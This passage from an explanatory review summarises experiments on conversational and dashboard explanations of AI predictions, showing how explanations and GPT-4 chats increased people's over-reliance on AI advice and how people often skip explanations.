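A fixed text covers only the questions its writer expected. If the officer wants to know how a longer time in the job would change the prediction, a chat system could run the model with that change and show her the result. Letting people ask such questions is meant to help them find the model's weak points.

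He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this on loan approvals with 306 people. Participants decided on each of ten applications, saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and decided again. One group had no explanations, and another had a dashboard with SHAP charts and four other kinds of explanation. Three groups got the same explanations through a chat. The basic chat offered set questions, another kept steering users back to the features they had named as reasons for their first decision, and a third let them type anything to GPT-4.

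| | Minutes for the study | Correct decisions | Switched when only the AI was right | Held firm when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with set questions | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat about the user's own reasons | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The differences in correct decisions could be due to chance, but the last column shows a much clearer difference. People who had decided correctly on their own abandoned that decision far more often when they had explanations, and those who chatted with GPT-4 almost always abandoned it. The GPT-4 group was also the worst at naming the features that had mattered most to the AI. The chat version designed to make people re-examine their own reasons did no better than the basic chat.

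GPT-4 users spent almost three times as long on the study as people without explanations, partly because the chat required them to look at two kinds of explanation per application. Even so, people rated the explanations about equally useful in every format. He et al. suspect that the chats gave people an illusion of understanding.

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) used a model with deliberate weaknesses for participants to discover. It predicted hourly bicycle rentals from too little data and had learned, for example, that strong wind increases demand. All 42 participants saw charts of each feature's effect. Half could also question an assistant built on an OpenAI model, and the other half could read a fixed page of questions and answers.

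After practising with feedback, both groups predicted rentals better than the model. The model's average error was 121 bicycles, compared with 101 for the chat group and 98 for the group that read the fixed page. The chat group answered 50% of questions about the model correctly and found 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the fixed-page group. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Participants spent an average of 74 minutes on the study but made only modest use of the help. With 42 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, though Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a larger sample would change the result.

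The case for chat rests more on convenience. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, gave five people with health backgrounds a chat and a dashboard that explained the same heart-disease model with the same SHAP values. Using the chat, four of the five correctly named the feature that had mattered most for one patient. Using the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model in general. The typical user rated the chat two points higher on a five-point scale for ease, clarity and how well they felt they understood, but trusted the two equally. The three who gave interviews wanted both in one tool.

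In this chat, the language model only chose which calculation to run. A template displayed the results, and the language model never received them, so it couldn't misreport them. That removes one source of error in narrated attributions, but one participant still mistakenly thought the language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had made the predictions.

### When readers would rather not look

All these designs require some effort from readers, and people often decline to make it. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants in Chan's main lending experiment allocated a real $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

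Some of this was deliberate avoidance. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the prediction, but more likely to skip the explanation when they knew it might involve race or gender. In one version, the gap was about 10 percentage points. It almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, so these people weren't just avoiding extra reading.

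In a second experiment, other participants misjudged what an explanation was worth. An AI had rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants should now give less weight to a rating based on the gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. Only when Chan guided them through the logic did it rise, by 23.7%.

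A loan officer who learns that the applicant's new job is a promotion may feel that she no longer needs the rationale. If she has to press a button to see it, she probably won't. Experiments that ask people to predict a model's output can hide this problem. Buçinca and colleagues point out that such tasks may force people to pay attention to explanations they would neglect at work.

Requiring every officer to decide first or read both sides would bypass the button, but people can also click through a compulsory step without thinking. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. According to *AI Watchdog*, their five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task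 alone.

This favours designs that take little effort to use. Most of Chan's participants looked at the risk score, so a warning about uncertainty should appear beside it, where they can see it without an extra click. A design could also reduce the reasons against a prediction to one question that the officer can answer quickly, such as "Is the new job a promotion?", though nobody has tested this.
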